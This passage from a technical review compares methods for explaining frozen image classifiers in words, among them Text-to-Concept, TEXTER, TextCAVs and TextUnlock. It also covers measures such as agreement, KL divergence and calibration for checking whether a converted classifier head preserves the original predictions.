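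In a harder test, Sammani and Deligiannis trained the mapper on all 1,000 ImageNet columns and then predicted columns for two other photograph collections, the scene categories of Places365 and the 47 texture categories of DTD, such as "striped". ResNet-50 classified 10.76% of the scenes and 14.36% of the textures correctly. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 2%, so the mapper carries over to some extent. The best of the nine classifiers they tested, BEiT-L, reached 19.18% and 20.27%. They quote 37.37% and 41.7% for CLIP but do not consider the methods directly comparable. This test cannot show whether the low accuracy comes from the mapper or from features that lack the necessary information.

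Christensen and colleagues started from a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet and found large differences between subjects. Only the new classes were possible answers in these results.

| New classes | Guessing | Wikipedia word vectors | CLIP text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 animals | 10% | 65.2% | 86.1% |
| 72 scenes | 1.4% | 19.7% | 38.1% |
| 50 bird species | 2% | 6.0% | 27.8% |

They attribute the low bird results to the distance between these species and ImageNet's classes. Another reason may be that the species resemble each other. In a separate test, with a classifier trained on birds, ICIS recognised only 5% of tree sparrow photographs and mostly confused them with other sparrows. A predicted column can apparently capture the general category but miss the details, which is a problem for explanations because people often want to know about those details.

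Even a very high score can be misleading. With BEiT-L, the phrase "10 legs" scored highest for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest this happens because the transformer divides the image into patches, and the fins in several patches resemble legs. They do not test this, and a badly predicted column for "10 legs" would explain the score equally well. A new column can also give weight to feature directions that the original head ignores.

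None of these experiments shows how far a word can be from the training names before its text score becomes unreliable. One could estimate this distance by withholding whole groups of classes, such as all dogs or all fish, and measuring how accuracy changes with the distance from each withheld name to the nearest training name. Until someone does this, scores for words close to the class names deserve more trust than scores for properties, materials or scenes.

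### Writing a sentence for an image

Sammani and Deligiannis use the text score to guide GPT-2, a small language model, in writing an explanation for one photograph. They leave GPT-2's weights frozen and attach a few adjustable vectors, called prefixes, which influence the words it produces. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-2 proposes its 512 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) for the sentence so far.
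2. Each proposal makes a possible sentence. T and the mapper turn each of these into a vector in feature space, and the program computes its cosine similarity with f.
3. Softmax turns the similarities into target probabilities, and the program adjusts the prefixes to make GPT-2's own probabilities more like them. A second loss keeps the language fluent.
4. GPT-2 adds the token that is now most likely, and the steps repeat until the sentence ends or reaches 20 tokens.

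The program repeats this procedure 20 times for each photograph and keeps the sentence that CLIP scores as the best match to the image. This takes about 35 seconds.

In their main example, a classifier misclassifies a leatherback turtle as a volcano, and the sentence includes fire, lava flows and "a bright red glow". They conclude that the classifier is not robust to changes in colour. That is plausible, but to test it they would need to recolour the photograph and see whether the prediction changes. They also report failures, such as a sentence for a pill bottle that includes caffeine and garlic powder, which they attribute to jars in the background.

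The search aims only at similarity with f. The volcano column helped to train the mapper, but it has no other part in the search. If a detail of the background is prominent in the features, it can enter the sentence even if it has no effect on the volcano logit. The developers of FaithTrace make a similar objection in a separate paper. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, argue that methods using the features of the whole image describe what is visible and not what drives the prediction. (They also write that Sammani and Deligiannis use CLIP's text encoder, which the latter deliberately avoid.)

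### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the classifier itself uses. Sammani and Deligiannis compared their sentences with those of four models trained on the example explanations in a collection called ImageNet-X, using 1,000 test images from the same collection. CLIP-Score measures how well the sentence matches the photograph according to CLIP. For the other measures, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the sentence. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compares the picture with the photograph, using one of two small networks. Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for the two images. The results for ResNet-50 are:

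| Measure | Uses the explained classifier | Best of the four trained models | Sammani and Deligiannis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score (higher is better) | No | 28.53 | 30.56 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet (lower is better) | No | 0.716 | 0.706 |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet (lower is better) | No | 0.620 | 0.614 |
| Feature similarity (higher is better) | Yes | 0.710 | 0.708 |

The clearest advantage is in CLIP-Score, but it is weak evidence because CLIP had already chosen the best of 20 sentences for each photograph. Neither CLIP-Score nor LPIPS involves ResNet-50, so an accurate caption could do well on both without explaining anything about the classifier.

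The method has no advantage on feature similarity, the only measure in the table that uses the explained classifier. It does clearly worse with some transformers, scoring 0.314 against 0.362 for DINOv2-B and 0.372 against 0.440 for BEiT-L. Sammani and Deligiannis discount this measure because cosine similarity ignores vector length, although their training loss and text score also use cosine similarity.

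Each trained model has the same CLIP-Score for every classifier in the comparison, which suggests that its sentences did not change with the classifier they were supposed to explain. If so, sentences written without reference to a classifier matched or outperformed sentences fitted to its features. Feature similarity could not then distinguish a faithful explanation from a good general description (own inference).

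In a last test, Sammani and Deligiannis added the 15 short phrases with the highest text scores to the class name and predicted the columns again. ResNet-50's accuracy with predicted columns rose from 63.42% to 73.66%, which they take as evidence that the phrases are faithful. The gain indicates that the phrases carry information about the features. But the method had selected them for their similarity to those features, so they could raise accuracy whether or not W relies on what they describe.

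## Borrowing a shared image-text space from CLIP or from captions

TextUnlock and the method of Sammani and Deligiannis use the names of a classifier's own classes to learn to link pictures and words. CLIP's training texts also mention materials, colours and places, so other methods connect the frozen classifier to CLIP's shared image-text space or train a new text encoder for the classifier on captions.

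### Text-to-Concept: a linear map into CLIP's space

Any photograph can go through both a classifier and CLIP's image encoder, which gives two vectors for the same picture. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used such pairs to fit a map from the classifier's vector to CLIP's. Their method, Text-to-Concept, has four steps:

1. Pass photographs from ImageNet's training set through the frozen classifier network, which gives the features f, and through CLIP's frozen image encoder, which gives a vector E. The photographs need no labels.
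2. Fit a linear map with a constant term, h, that predicts E from f.
3. Put the query into several prompts, such as "a bad photo of the {}", encode them with CLIP's text encoder and average the results into one vector t.
4. For a new photograph, compute the cosine similarity between h(f) and t. This is the text score.

Step 2 is an ordinary least-squares regression over N photographs:

$$h(f) = A f + b, \qquad \min_{A,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big\| A f(x) + b - E(x) \big\|^2$$

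Moayeri and colleagues used a version of CLIP whose vectors have 512 numbers, so their map for ResNet-50 holds about 1.05 million numbers (own arithmetic), compared with 26.8 million in TextUnlock's mapper. They chose a linear map because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features. In one of their tests, a random fifth of ImageNet's training photographs was roughly enough to fit such a map.

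Rearranging the text score makes it clearer what the map computes (own derivation, which ignores the division by vector lengths):

$$t \cdot h(f) = (A^{\top} t) \cdot f + t \cdot b$$

The vector Aᵀt gives each of the 2,048 features a weight, so it works like a new column of W for the query. With least squares, predicting E and then taking the dot product with t gives the same result as predicting t · E directly. The text score is therefore the best linear prediction, from the classifier's features, of the score CLIP would give the same photograph.

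### How well the map works

Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps between many pairs of networks and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the target vectors that a map predicts on test images. R² was often above 0.6. They also measured retained accuracy by mapping one network's features into another network's space, applying the second network's class head, and dividing the resulting accuracy by the second network's own. Maps into CLIP's space did well on this measure, but maps out of it did worse, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to CLIP's shorter vectors.

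A high R² means that the classifier's features predict much of CLIP's vector, but the map may still discard most of what is in the features. Reducing 2,048 numbers to 512 leaves at least 1,536 independent directions in feature space that don't affect any query's dot product (own arithmetic), and the class head may rely on some of them.

The main test was zero-shot classification, in which the class with the highest text score is the prediction. The networks had about 25 million parameters each and had trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP model had about 80 million. Moayeri and colleagues show most accuracies by model only in charts, but the pattern across tasks is clear:

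| Task | Accuracy with mapped features |
|---|---|
| 17 broad groups of animals, such as turtles | 85% for self-supervised transformers, which had trained without labels |
| Textures and simple shapes | Far above chance |
| Solid patches of colour | Above CLIP for most networks |
| Handwritten digits and house numbers | Barely above chance for most networks, far below CLIP |

The colour result comes from only 11 uniform patches, one per colour, so a single patch changes the accuracy by nine points (own arithmetic). Colour did worse in real photographs. With ResNet-50, Moayeri and colleagues used text scores to detect 28 attributes in RIVAL10, a labelled photograph collection. On average, a photograph with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. Parts of objects were the easiest to detect and colours the hardest.

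They also tried fitting the linear map to class names instead of CLIP's image vectors. Using the correct labels, they adjusted the map until each photograph's mapped features were closest to the text vector of its class. This map was about 5 points more accurate than the regression on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11 points less accurate on unrelated ones such as hair colour, textures and shapes. Training on class names only optimizes the map to separate the classes, so it can lose other information in the features. TextUnlock also trains on class names, though with the classifier's own probabilities and a nonlinear mapper, so it may have the same weakness (own inference).

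Moayeri and colleagues also suggest a version that needs no images. This would mean finding a map that reproduces the class head W when combined with CLIP's class-name embeddings. They expect this might preserve the classifier's behaviour faithfully, but an exact solution will usually not exist for ResNet-50. CLIP's 512 embedding dimensions are too few to reproduce W exactly, as are MiniLM's 384 in TextUnlock (own derivation).

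### TEXTER: selecting the features that decide the prediction

Text-to-Concept compares the query with the features of the whole image, whatever the classifier predicted. Yamauchi and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which a classifier recognised a person. The best-matching phrases were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", which describe the photograph but do not explain the prediction. Their method TEXTER first selects the features that contributed to the predicted class and only then translates them:

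1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the classifier's features, rewrites f as a much longer vector that is mostly zeros. The aim is for each entry, or unit, to represent one recognisable thing. For ResNet-50 there are 16,384 units, of which at most a tenth are active for any image (own arithmetic).
2. The program calculates how much each unit contributed to the logit of the predicted class and keeps the top six.
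3. It generates an artificial picture, the concept image, by adjusting it over 512 steps to make those six units as active as possible.
4. It cuts six patches from the concept image and passes each through the classifier network and then through the Text-to-Concept map.
5. It compares the results with a list of phrases, the concept bank, and returns the three with the highest average similarity.

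Step 2 uses integrated gradients, which multiplies a unit's value by the average slope of the logit as all the units rise from zero to their actual values. The autoencoder's output stage and the class head are both linear, so the slope is constant and a unit's contribution is its value times its weight for the class (own derivation). Suppose a "cushion" unit has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.1 for "cat", while a "whiskers" unit has a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5. Their contributions are 0.5 and 3, so TEXTER would rank whiskers higher even though the cushion is more prominent in the features. The selection depends on W, which Text-to-Concept's score does not use.

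The concept bank has 130 phrases for each predicted class. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. Because both models write phrases to suit the class before the classifier's features have any influence, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the method works. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that TEXTER cannot return a concept missing from the bank. If a classifier recognised a cat by a watermark, neither language model would be likely to suggest a watermark as a concept.

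They first tested whether the classifier assigns the concept image to the same class as the original photograph. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet test images for which it did.

| Classifier | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 (self-supervised) | 79% | 48% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (self-supervised transformer) | 8% | 89% |

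The autoencoder is essential for the transformers, but it makes the concept images of the convolutional networks worse. High values mean that a picture built from six units is usually enough to produce the class. This is a modest result because the program chose those units for raising that class's logit, and it doesn't show how much the rest of the original photograph contributed.

The other tests compare TEXTER's phrases with Text-to-Concept's and with phrases picked at random from the same bank. CLIP-Score again measures how well the phrases match an image according to CLIP. For insertion and deletion, a model called CLIPSeg marks the region that a phrase describes. The program gradually adds this region to a blank image, or removes it from the photograph, and records the classifier's score for the class. The results for ResNet-50 are:

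| Measure | Random phrases | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score with the concept image (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Score with the original photograph (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

Each method has the higher CLIP-Score on the kind of image from which it derived its phrases, so these two rows don't show which is more faithful. Insertion and deletion are more informative because they use the classifier's response. TEXTER does better than random phrases on both, but only slightly for ResNet-50. The difference is larger for DINO ResNet-50, at 0.549 against 0.508 for insertion and 0.288 against 0.338 for deletion. Text-to-Concept does about as well as random phrases for both networks, which supports the criticism that similarity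 to the whole image reveals little about the reason for a prediction.

These tests used only 100 photographs, and CLIPSeg is built on CLIP. Yamauchi and colleagues also acknowledge that masking, like heatmaps, handles descriptions of overlapping regions poorly.

### Concept vectors in the classifier's own feature space

A concept can also be represented as a vector in the classifier's feature space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) makes such vectors from example images. For "striped", the method would train a linear classifier to separate the features of photographs of striped objects from those of random photographs. The direction that separates them is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Each new concept needs its own set of photographs, which is expensive in fields such as medicine, where experts have to label them.

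Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, replaced the photographs with text. They fit a linear map p from CLIP's space into feature space and a second map r in the other direction. Part of the loss compares each map's output with the true vector for the same image. The rest checks round trips, for example that a text vector t returns to its starting point:

$$\| r(p(t)) - t \|$$

This lets them train on texts that have no matching photograph. Moayeri and colleagues had tried mapping text into feature space without round trips and found it less effective than mapping features into CLIP's space.

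After training, the vector for a concept is v = p(t). TextCAVs does not compare v with a photograph. It measures how fast the logit of a class rises as the features move in the direction of v. When v is in the space just before the class head, this sensitivity is simply the dot product of v and the class's column in W:

$$S = w_{\text{class}} \cdot v$$

The calculation needs no image and describes the class as a whole. It also uses W, so a property that is easy to detect in the features but has no effect on the class gets a sensitivity near zero, if the map is accurate.

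Nicolson and colleagues list the concepts with the highest sensitivity for several classes of the standard ResNet-50. The list for "bullfrog" includes "green frog", "western toad" and "snapping turtle", and the list for "cellphone" includes "mp3 player" and "walkman". They consider the lists reasonable. However, most entries are similar animals or objects rather than properties, and a program that only compared words would probably produce similar lists (own inference).

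Their experiment with chest X-rays is stronger evidence. They trained one ResNet-50 on the normal data and another on data they had deliberately biased by removing every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A network trained on the biased data could learn to predict atelectasis by detecting devices. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by sensitivity, using BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Among the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, the number that mentioned support devices rose from 13 for the normal network to 44 for the biased one, while the number related to atelectasis itself fell from 28 to 2.

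The normal network's lists also contained irrelevant sentences. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these could come from unexpected features in the classifier, errors in the map or noise in the gradients. Gradient noise seems unlikely here, because with a linear class head the gradient is exactly the class's column in W (own argument). A user looking at one list cannot tell whether the classifier or the map is responsible.

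Comparing two classifiers helps with this. In a contest to find trojans (faults planted in image classifiers), TextCAVs ranked concepts by the difference in sensitivity between the altered network and a clean one, according to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024). Subtracting the clean network's score removes much of what CLIP and the map contribute to both scores (own argument). Nicolson and colleagues report that the method came third and that they used it to identify all four secret trojans.

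*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate vector for each concept instead of a general map. The training data are 1,000 unlabelled photographs, called probe images: the 500 that best match the concept according to CLIP and the 500 that match it worst. Training adjusts the vector until its cosine similarity with the classifier's features for each photograph is close to CLIP's similarity between that photograph and the text.

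CLIP's similarities have a different average and spread from those in the classifier's space, so Huang and colleagues rescale them first. In an example with invented numbers, if CLIP's similarities average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a value of 0.28 is two deviations above average. If the classifier's similarities average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the target is also two deviations above average, which is 0.7. They measured how accurately the vectors separate photographs with and without a concept, averaged over 468 concepts. For ResNet-50, ordinary CAVs reached 71.3%, while the new vectors reached 67.5% without rescaling and 74.2% with it. Further refinements raised this to 76.5%, compared with 72.4% for Text-to-Concept.

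These results depend on 10 positive and 10 negative example photographs for every concept, as well as text. Separately, Huang and colleagues use the vectors to retrain the class head, which raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 76.47% but changes the original classifier.

### Training a text encoder on captions

One can repeat CLIP's training with the classifier's image network in place of CLIP's, rather than connect the classifier to CLIP. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) locks the image network's weights and trains only the text side on captioned images. A linear layer can give the image and text vectors the same number of dimensions. Nonlinear layers brought no significant improvement in early trials. This may be because the text encoder can adapt to the image network, unlike TextUnlock's, which is fixed (own inference).

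Locking the image network improved zero-shot accuracy. Using a private collection of 4 billion image-text pairs, Zhai and colleagues reached 70.1% on ImageNet with a locked network, 57.2% when the same network's weights could change, and 50.6% with a network trained from scratch. They suggest that captions are good for learning how words relate to images but too noisy to produce the best image features.

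The disadvantage is that this method needs a lot of data. The best model reached 85.2% on ImageNet after processing 18 billion image-text pairs, including repeats. A model trained on public data reached 75.7%, using about 25 million captioned images and a network already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Text-to-Concept needs no captions because it uses a text encoder already trained on them.

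The method also works with self-supervised networks such as DINO, which have no class head, so it doesn't depend on W. A high score for "striped" means only that the text encoder can detect stripes from the image network's features. An operator would still need a measure such as the sensitivity in TextCAVs to find out whether the class head uses stripes.

### Does a map to CLIP explain the classifier or CLIP?

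Sammani and colleagues' objection to methods that rely on CLIP, including their worry about written words, also applies to Text-to-Concept. They argue that, in practice, Text-to-Concept interprets CLIP and not the classifier. They also object that it discards the classifier's class probabilities, but this is true only when the text scores replace W's predictions.

The map receives only the classifier's features, so two photographs with identical features get identical text scores, even if CLIP would score them differently. For example, the linear map cannot detect written words in an image if the classifier's features contain no information about them.

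This reply is correct that the map can't add anything to what the classifier detects, but the map still learns from CLIP how to use that information. Suppose a classifier's features register water but nothing about fish. Most fish in the training photographs are in water, so the regression gives the water features a positive weight for the query "fish", and an aquarium with water but no fish gets a high score. The map can also pick up CLIP's own associations. If CLIP gives higher scores for "doctor" to people in white coats, the mapped score will also rise for white coats, provided the classifier's features register them (own argument).

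The digit test counts against the specific fear about written words, since most mapped networks barely beat chance at recognising digits, while CLIP did far better. But a network that can't read could still have a milder bias. For example, features that respond to lettering in general could raise the score for "packaging". A more direct test would be to add the word "pizza" to photographs of dogs and compare how much the "pizza" score changes with and without the map.

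Moayeri and colleagues also translated the class head into words. They passed each class's column in W through the map to CLIP's space and used GPT-2 to turn the result into a single word. For ResNet-50, human judges said the word described the main object in photographs of the class 71% of the time and something relevant to the photographs 95% of the time. No photograph passes through CLIP in this test, so the meaning has to come from the classifier's weights and the map. However, the map was fitted on photographs of the same classes.

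The X-ray experiment is the best evidence that such methods respond to the classifier. Both networks used the same BiomedCLIP and the same list of sentences, so CLIP alone cannot explain why the number of sentences about devices rose from 13 to 44. But each network needed its own map, and Nicolson and colleagues do not specify whether they fitted the biased network's map on the biased images. If they did, some of the difference could come from the map.

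The objection that these methods explain only CLIP is therefore too strong, but it is a good reason not to trust a single text score. The difference in scores between two classifiers is more reliable, provided both use the same CLIP model and their maps were trained on the same images.

The best method depends mainly on the available data. An operator with no images can map text into the classifier's weights, and one with unlabelled images can use TextUnlock or a map to CLIP. The map to CLIP is probably better for queries about properties, because CLIP's training texts describe them. Training on captions makes sense only if the operator has millions of captioned images.

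| Route | Data needed besides the ready-made models | Predictions identical by construction? | What supplies the notion of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextUnlock | Class names and unlabelled images | Only if W still makes them; the new head approximates W | A text-only encoder such as MiniLM |
| Text mapped to weight columns, by Sammani and Deligiannis | Class names and W; no images | Yes, if W still makes them | A text-only encoder such as MPNet |
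| Text-to-Concept | Unlabelled images | Yes, if W still makes them | CLIP |
| TEXTER | Unlabelled images, plus phrases from two language models | Yes | CLIP, choosing among the language models' phrases |
| TextCAVs | Unlabelled images and a collection of texts | Yes | CLIP or a specialised version such as BiomedCLIP |
| LG-CAV | 1,000 probe images per concept; the main tests added 20 labelled examples | Yes, unless the class head is retrained | CLIP |
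| Locked-image text training | Millions to billions of captioned images | Yes, if W still makes them | A text encoder trained on captions for this image network |

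## Checking that predictions and probabilities are preserved

TextUnlock's text-based head is meant to replace the class head W, so any change in the predictions has to be measured. Sammani and colleagues write that the method preserves the classifier's distribution because they trained the mapper to do so. This was the aim of the training, and their evidence that it succeeded is mainly accuracy.

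### Accuracy before and after conversion

*Unlocking Open-Set Language Accessibility in Vision Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025, first preprint version) gives figures for 39 classifiers, each tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before and after conversion. The mappers were trained only on the separate training set. The table shows eight of these classifiers, and I calculated the last column.

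| Classifier | Type | Original accuracy | Converted accuracy | Change in points | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-21 | Transformer with convolutions | 81.27% | 80.45% | −0.82 | −410 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Transformer | 84.37% | 83.55% | −0.82 | −410 |
| Swin V2 Tiny | Transformer | 82.07% | 81.44% | −0.63 | −315 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 76.13% | 75.80% | −0.33 | −165 |
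| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | 84.06% | 83.88% | −0.18 | −90 |
| DenseNet-161 | Convolutional | 77.14% | 77.04% | −0.10 | −50 |
| ResNeXt-50, newer training recipe | Convolutional | 80.88% | 80.79% | −0.09 | −45 |
| DINOv2-B | Transformer | 84.22% | 84.40% | +0.18 | +90 |

Sammani and colleagues report an average drop of about 0.2 points, which is correct for the 31 classifiers in the preprint's main table. The eight classifiers in its appendix lost 0.57 points on average. Across all 39, the mean drop is 0.28 points and the median is 0.20 (own arithmetic).

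Transformers lost more than convolutional networks, averaging 0.41 points compared with 0.19 (own arithmetic, counting CvT-21 as a transformer). Mapper size may be part of the reason, since smaller mappers did worse in the tests on ResNet-50. The mapper's width depends on the number of features, which is 768 for ViT-B/16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-Small also has 768 features but lost only 0.20 points, so size can't be the whole explanation (own inference).

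The accuracy measured before conversion also depends on details of the test. For the newer ResNet-50 weights, Sammani and colleagues measured 80.34%, while PyTorch lists 80.858%. Different resizing of the photographs is a likely cause. This half-point gap is larger than the 0.20 points that these weights lost in conversion, so a fair comparison has to give both heads the same pixels.

Sammani and colleagues also tested concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts first and predict the class from those scores alone, on three other image collections. With ResNet-50, these models reached 51.57% accuracy on Places365 (scenes), 94.22% on EuroSAT (satellite images) and 68.88% on DTD (textures). The table compares them with models built on CLIP but does not list the original classifiers' accuracy, so it shows that the converted models are competitive but gives little evidence about whether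 the original predictions were preserved. On ImageNet, where both figures exist, the concept stage lowers accuracy more than the change of head does. ResNet-50 reaches 73.9% with the concept stage, 2.2 points below the original.

### What accuracy leaves open

Two heads can classify the same number of images correctly but be correct on different images. ResNet-50's original head is correct on 38,065 of the validation images and the text-based head on 37,900. The table gives three invented breakdowns that would each produce these totals.

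| | Fewest possible changes | An intermediate case | Most possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after | 165 | 2,500 | 12,100 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 2,335 | 11,935 |
| Wrong before, wrong after in a different class | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Images with a changed prediction | 165 | 6,335 | 24,035 |
| Agreement | 99.67% | 87.33% | 51.93% |

The limits follow from the two accuracies alone (own derivation). The heads must disagree on at least 0.33% of images, the difference between their accuracies. For the upper limit, 76.13% and 75.80% add up to 151.93%, so both heads must be right on at least 51.93% of images. They agree on all of those, which leaves at most 48.07% for disagreement. Writing A for the original head's accuracy, A′ for the new head's and D for the share of images on which they disagree,

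$$|A - A'| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min\big(1,\ (1 - A) + (1 - A')\big)$$

Higher accuracy narrows the range of possible agreement between the original and modified classifiers, but not enough to show that predictions are preserved. The most accurate classifier in the preprint, a version of ViT-L/16, went from 88.06% to 87.61% accuracy, and those figures guarantee only that its predictions before and after the change match on at least 75.67% of images.

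TextUnlock's two heads are very unlikely to disagree as often as the upper limit allows, because both receive the same features and one learned from the other. Realistically, agreement could be closer to 99% or to 90%, and the accuracy figures cannot show which.

A gain in accuracy also means that predictions have changed. DINOv2-B's text-based head classifies 90 more images correctly than the original head, so their predictions must differ on at least 90 images. An engineer can't use the text-based head to investigate a mistake that only the original head makes.

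### Measures that compare the two heads directly

Comparing the heads image by image removes this ambiguity. As before, o is the original distribution for an image and q is the new head's. Five measures are useful:

- Agreement is the share of images on which o and q have the same top class.
- Flips are the images on which the top class changes. Their direction matters, so a report should count right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to a different wrong class separately.
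- The KL divergence from o to q, averaged over the images, takes every class probability into account.
- Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no class in common.
- Calibration error measures how far a head's stated confidence is from its actual rate of correct answers.

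Suppose the original head gives an image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for tiger, zebra and goldfish, and the new head gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The top class is tiger in both, so the image counts as an agreement. The other two measures for a single image come out as

$$D_{KL} = 0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 = 0.0851$$

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.7 - 0.5| + |0.2 - 0.3| + |0.1 - 0.2|\big) = 0.2$$

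The divergence is about 0.085 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The total variation distance, which is easier to interpret, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two heads give to any class or group of classes. Here it is 0.2, because the group "zebra or goldfish" has a probability of 0.3 under one head and 0.5 under the other, and no group differs by more.

KL divergence is more sensitive than total variation distance to classes that the new head almost rules out. If a class falls from 1% to 0.0001%, that adds 0.092 nats to the KL divergence, more than the whole divergence in the example, but only 0.005 to the total variation distance (own arithmetic). KL divergence is therefore the better measure for an operator who cares about rare but serious classes, and total variation is better for one who reads probabilities off the screen.

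By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example, this bound is 0.206, just above the actual distance of 0.2. The top class cannot change while the total variation distance is less than half the gap between the two highest original probabilities (own derivation). In the example, the gap is 0.5, so tiger stays on top at any distance below 0.25. For an image with original probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, a distance of 0.01 can be enough to change the prediction, so changed predictions should be concentrated among images whose two highest original probabilities were close.

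Calibration error needs many images. The usual procedure sorts them into bins by top probability, for example 80% to 90%, and compares the average top probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \big|$$

In this formula, n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total number of images. If the images in one bin have an average top probability of 85% and the head is right on 80% of them, the gap for that bin is 5 points. Calibration error compares a head's probabilities with the labels, not with the other head's probabilities. A head that overstates its confidence by 5 points everywhere has the same calibration error as one that understates it by 5, so equal errors don't establish that the probabilities match.

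Some failures are easy to detect quickly because they produce large errors. If the mapper was trained without a temperature scale, as in the printed loss, no ImageNet probability could exceed 0.73%. With an accuracy of 75.80%, the calibration error would then be at least 75 points, and the total variation distance would be at least 0.89 for any image where the original head gave one class a probability of 90% (own arithmetic).

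Agreement, KL divergence and total variation need no labels, because they only compare one head's output with the other's. Any photograph can therefore serve as a test image, including one that shows nothing on the class list. Only the direction of flips and the calibration error require labels.

### Copies that match in accuracy but not in behaviour

Research on knowledge distillation gives some idea of how much a copy can differ from its original. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured agreement and average KL divergence between teachers and students. In their most informative tests, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. They trained the students on the teacher's probabilities without labels, as TextUnlock does.

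One test used a 20-layer ResNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher's accuracy was 70.5%. Over ten runs, the students agreed with the teacher on only 77.2% of test images, with an average KL divergence of 0.836 nats. Students that started from the same random weights as the teacher did no better, with 77.1% agreement and a divergence of 0.838 nats.

In another test, with a 56-layer ResNet, Stanton and colleagues enlarged the training set with artificial images. Agreement rose but stayed below 80% even with the largest set. With the smaller sets, the students were more accurate than their teacher. Stanton and colleagues point out that this is possible only because the copying failed, since a perfect copy would make all the teacher's mistakes. By the same reasoning, DINOv2-B's gain of 0.18 points means that some of its predictions changed.

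They traced the problem mainly to optimisation. An exact solution existed, but ordinary training did not reach it from a distant starting point. Even on their training images, the 20-layer students agreed with the teacher only 78.95% of the time after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% trained teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, but not when the teacher's share was 25%.

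On easier tasks, a student can closely copy its teacher even when the teacher is not very accurate. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, which gave it an accuracy of 84% to 86%. Students with the same architecture, trained on its answers to a much larger set of images, reached over 99% agreement with it.

None of these percentages is an estimate for TextUnlock. A distilled student learns the whole path from pixels to probabilities, whereas the mapper starts from the classifier's own features and learns only the last stage, so its agreement with the classifier should be much higher. The mapper's task is harder in one respect, because a 384-dimensional text space generally can't hold an exact copy of the head. The studies mainly cast doubt on the assumption that a network trained on a model's probabilities will reproduce the model once its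 accuracy matches.

Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained groups of networks as teachers on one half, and trained students on the teachers' answers to either half. Students that reused the teachers' images were more accurate, but they agreed less often with their teachers and were worse calibrated than students that used fresh images. Using both halves combined these advantages. These results are another reason to add fresh unlabelled photographs when training a mapper, even if they don't improve accuracy (own inference).

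Dividing both models' logits by 4 before softmax during training also helped, more than most changes to the images did. This flattens the probabilities, so unlikely classes have more influence on the loss. An operator could try the same with a mapper, although a text head with so few dimensions might fit the unlikely classes better at the expense of the likely ones (own inference).

Later studies disagree on whether accuracy and agreement go together. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave students between 2% and 100% of the teacher's training data and compared them with networks trained on labels. Agreement with the teacher was always below 100%. In contrast to the 2021 results, gains in agreement correlated strongly with gains in accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025)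 reports that distillation made students' answers to mathematical and commonsense problems more like the teacher's, but that this similarity was only weakly related to the students' performance.

The correlation between accuracy and agreement that Lanzillotta and colleagues found is of limited use for checking a converted classifier. It includes students trained on very little data, whose accuracy and agreement can both rise a lot. Distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8% with a tenth of CIFAR-100, but only from 74.4% to 76.5% with the full dataset. The accuracy of TextUnlock's heads is within a percentage point of the originals, and differences that small can indicate little about agreement (own inference).

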